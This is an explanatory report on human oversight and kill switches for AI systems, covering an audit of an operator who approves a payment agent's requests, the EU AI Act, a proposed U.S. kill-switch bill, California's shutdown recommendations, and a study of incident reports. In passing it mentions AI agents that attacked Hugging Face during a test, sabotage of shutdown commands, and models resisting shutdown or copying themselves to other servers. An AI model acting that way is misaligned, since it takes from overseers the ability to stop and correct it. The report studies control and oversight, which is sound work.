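The auditor can firmly reject the earlier assumption that an operator notices 90% of problems and decides to stop 95% of those, because such an operator would have caught about 34 of the 40 bad requests. Even at the top of the interval, the audited operator misses 31% of bad requests, which is three times the failure probability allowed at the lowest safety integrity level. The company shouldn't rely on her approval alone for any payment it can't afford to lose.

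The estimate of 10 missed requests is much less reliable. If 10 of the 12 vetoes were mistakes, she stopped only 2 harmful requests and probably missed about 2 more. The auditor should check each veto against the original invoice. The estimate could also be wrong if the planted requests were easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

A median review time of 3 seconds is concerning but doesn't prove carelessness. The operator can safely approve a familiar electricity bill in that time, and she may spend a minute on an unusual request. The auditor should compare how long she spent on the planted requests she caught and on those she missed. If she spent 40 seconds on each one she caught and 3 on each one she missed, approval fatigue or haste may be the problem. If she spent 40 seconds on every one, she probably lacked the information to recognize those she missed, and more time wouldn't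 help.

A small random sample of her approvals would probably miss rare harmful ones. If 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. Raising that to 97% would take a sample of 3,000. The auditor would do better to examine every payment to a new or changed bank account.

The 22 catches also don't prove that a veto takes effect. Even if all 12 real vetoes worked, the gate's true failure rate could be as high as 22%. If the 22 planted refusals passed through the same gate and all worked, the auditor has 34 successes, and the upper limit falls to about 8%.

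### What the law asks for

A law can require a mechanism for stopping an AI system, a competent person to use it, or proof that it works. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven, including the EU's AI Act. The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill, and California has an executive order and a set of recommendations.

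| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Mechanism | Competent person | Proof that the stop works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Yes | Yes | Assessment before sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not enacted | Yes | No | Only after an emergency order |
| California's executive order | In force | No | No | No |
| California's recommendations | Not binding | Yes | For auditors | Yes, repeatedly |

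Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's invoices is probably outside both groups.

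The Act is weaker on requiring proof that an override works. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation before selling the system, but Article 14 doesn't set a failure rate or a deadline in seconds, or require recurring drills. Perez also points out that no public authority has the power to use the stop button. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can make a provider withdraw a general-purpose model. A provider that doesn't comply with the Commission risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

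Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

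The definition of an incident includes sabotage of a shutdown command, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the bill would not have covered them. An unreleased model may also fall below the revenue threshold, because it hasn't earned anything. The Secretary could change the threshold by rule but not the definition of an incident.

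The bill sets no requirements for the person operating the switch. It requires an audit only after the Secretary has ordered action and the company has confirmed that it obeyed. It also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could excuse a company whose switch had never worked, if the company repaired it within 30 days of the emergency that revealed the fault.

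IT Brew mentions a related Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" to help shut down AI systems. The proposal implies a mechanism, but IT Brew's description doesn't mention a competent operator or proof that the button works. A 23 November blog post from Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, lists three pending shutdown proposals from California and Congress.

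The US government can sometimes force a stop without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order therefore stopped the models much more broadly than its terms required. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order.

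### California's order and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 told officials to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the ideas officials had to consider, including a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep verifying.

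The state's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the day of the deadline. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, state officials could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Unlike the federal bill, the proposal would not require an incident first. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger passes.

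The recommendations call for more proof than the federal bill. CalMatters reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that independent bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

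All of this needs legislation, which California's lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. The state has already enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, so it may have auditors before any law requires a switch for them to test.

### Is the law what's missing?

Perez argues that the usual obstacle to stopping harmful AI is a lack of legal authority. Perez started with 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, what was missing. Perez resolved disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided the hard cases personally.

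Financial Express reported that roughly 80% of the incidents had no usable stop. The October version of the study supports a different claim, which is that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those, somebody could have used an available stop but didn't, so the share without a usable stop is 52%. The table also separates out agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. (The 47 follows by subtraction from Perez's other figures.)

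| What happened | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 (20%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 (28%) | 47 (39%) |
| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 (42%) | 5 (4%) |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 (10%) | 30 (25%) |

Missing authority accounts for four-fifths of the incidents in the last two rows. One of Perez's examples is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

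The database collects things that went wrong, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stops. As Perez acknowledges, a stop that prevented the harm is less likely to appear in the database. The figure also depends on how Perez defines a stop, and the definition seems to be applied inconsistently. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests, although it came after a car had killed a pedestrian.

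The classification of what was missing is less reliable. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and Perez's statistics imply that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. No agreement figure exists for the choice between missing law and missing technology. Perez also decided in advance to classify deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as legal gaps, and says the result depends heavily on this choice. Stops that would have needed technology nobody had yet built also counted as "possible", which helps explain why none of the 1,213 incidents was classified as impossible to stop.

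Perez's main findings still hold when the analysis includes only incidents on which both models agreed. Apart from the rule on deepfakes, Perez also settled close cases against the study's argument. The broad conclusion about deepfakes, biased scoring and other harmful information therefore seems reasonable.

It doesn't carry over to agents, as Perez's own breakdown shows. Among agentic systems, missing technology was six times as common as missing authority, and an available stop that nobody used was more common than either. These figures come from only 120 incidents, two-thirds of which involved physical harm, and six of the 30 technical gaps concerned software agents. Still, they fit a company that runs its own purchasing agent. The company already has the authority to stop the agent, so its money is better spent on the stop mechanism and the person who has to use it.

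### Blaming the operator

A rule that requires human oversight can give a company someone to blame without making its system safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Perez cites, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that such policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. Green was writing about government decisions, but Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports the same worry about agents, since most of its testers approved a dangerous command. A company could appoint an operator who does no better, satisfy a rule that only requires an overseer, and use the log of her approval to blame her after an accident.

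A defender of these rules can reply that without them, stopping the system may be nobody's job. In 47 of the agentic incidents, nobody stopped the system although somebody could have, and removing the duty to watch would have done little to help. Green would also keep algorithms supervised, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

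The AI Act places duties on the provider and the deployer and requires the overseer to have real authority. But it doesn't require the provider or the deployer to measure how many harmful actions the overseer catches. The tests that California's experts recommend would show whether the switch works, but not whether the operator notices when she needs it.

Good audit records can make it harder to blame the operator unfairly. In the worked audit, she decided on 10,052 requests, including the planted ones. At 20 seconds each, that would have taken about 56 hours. If her employer allowed her ten hours, the records show that she couldn't have reviewed the requests properly, and the employer bears much of the responsibility for the ones she missed. If she had 60 hours and a clear warning on her screen, the employer has a much better case for blaming her.
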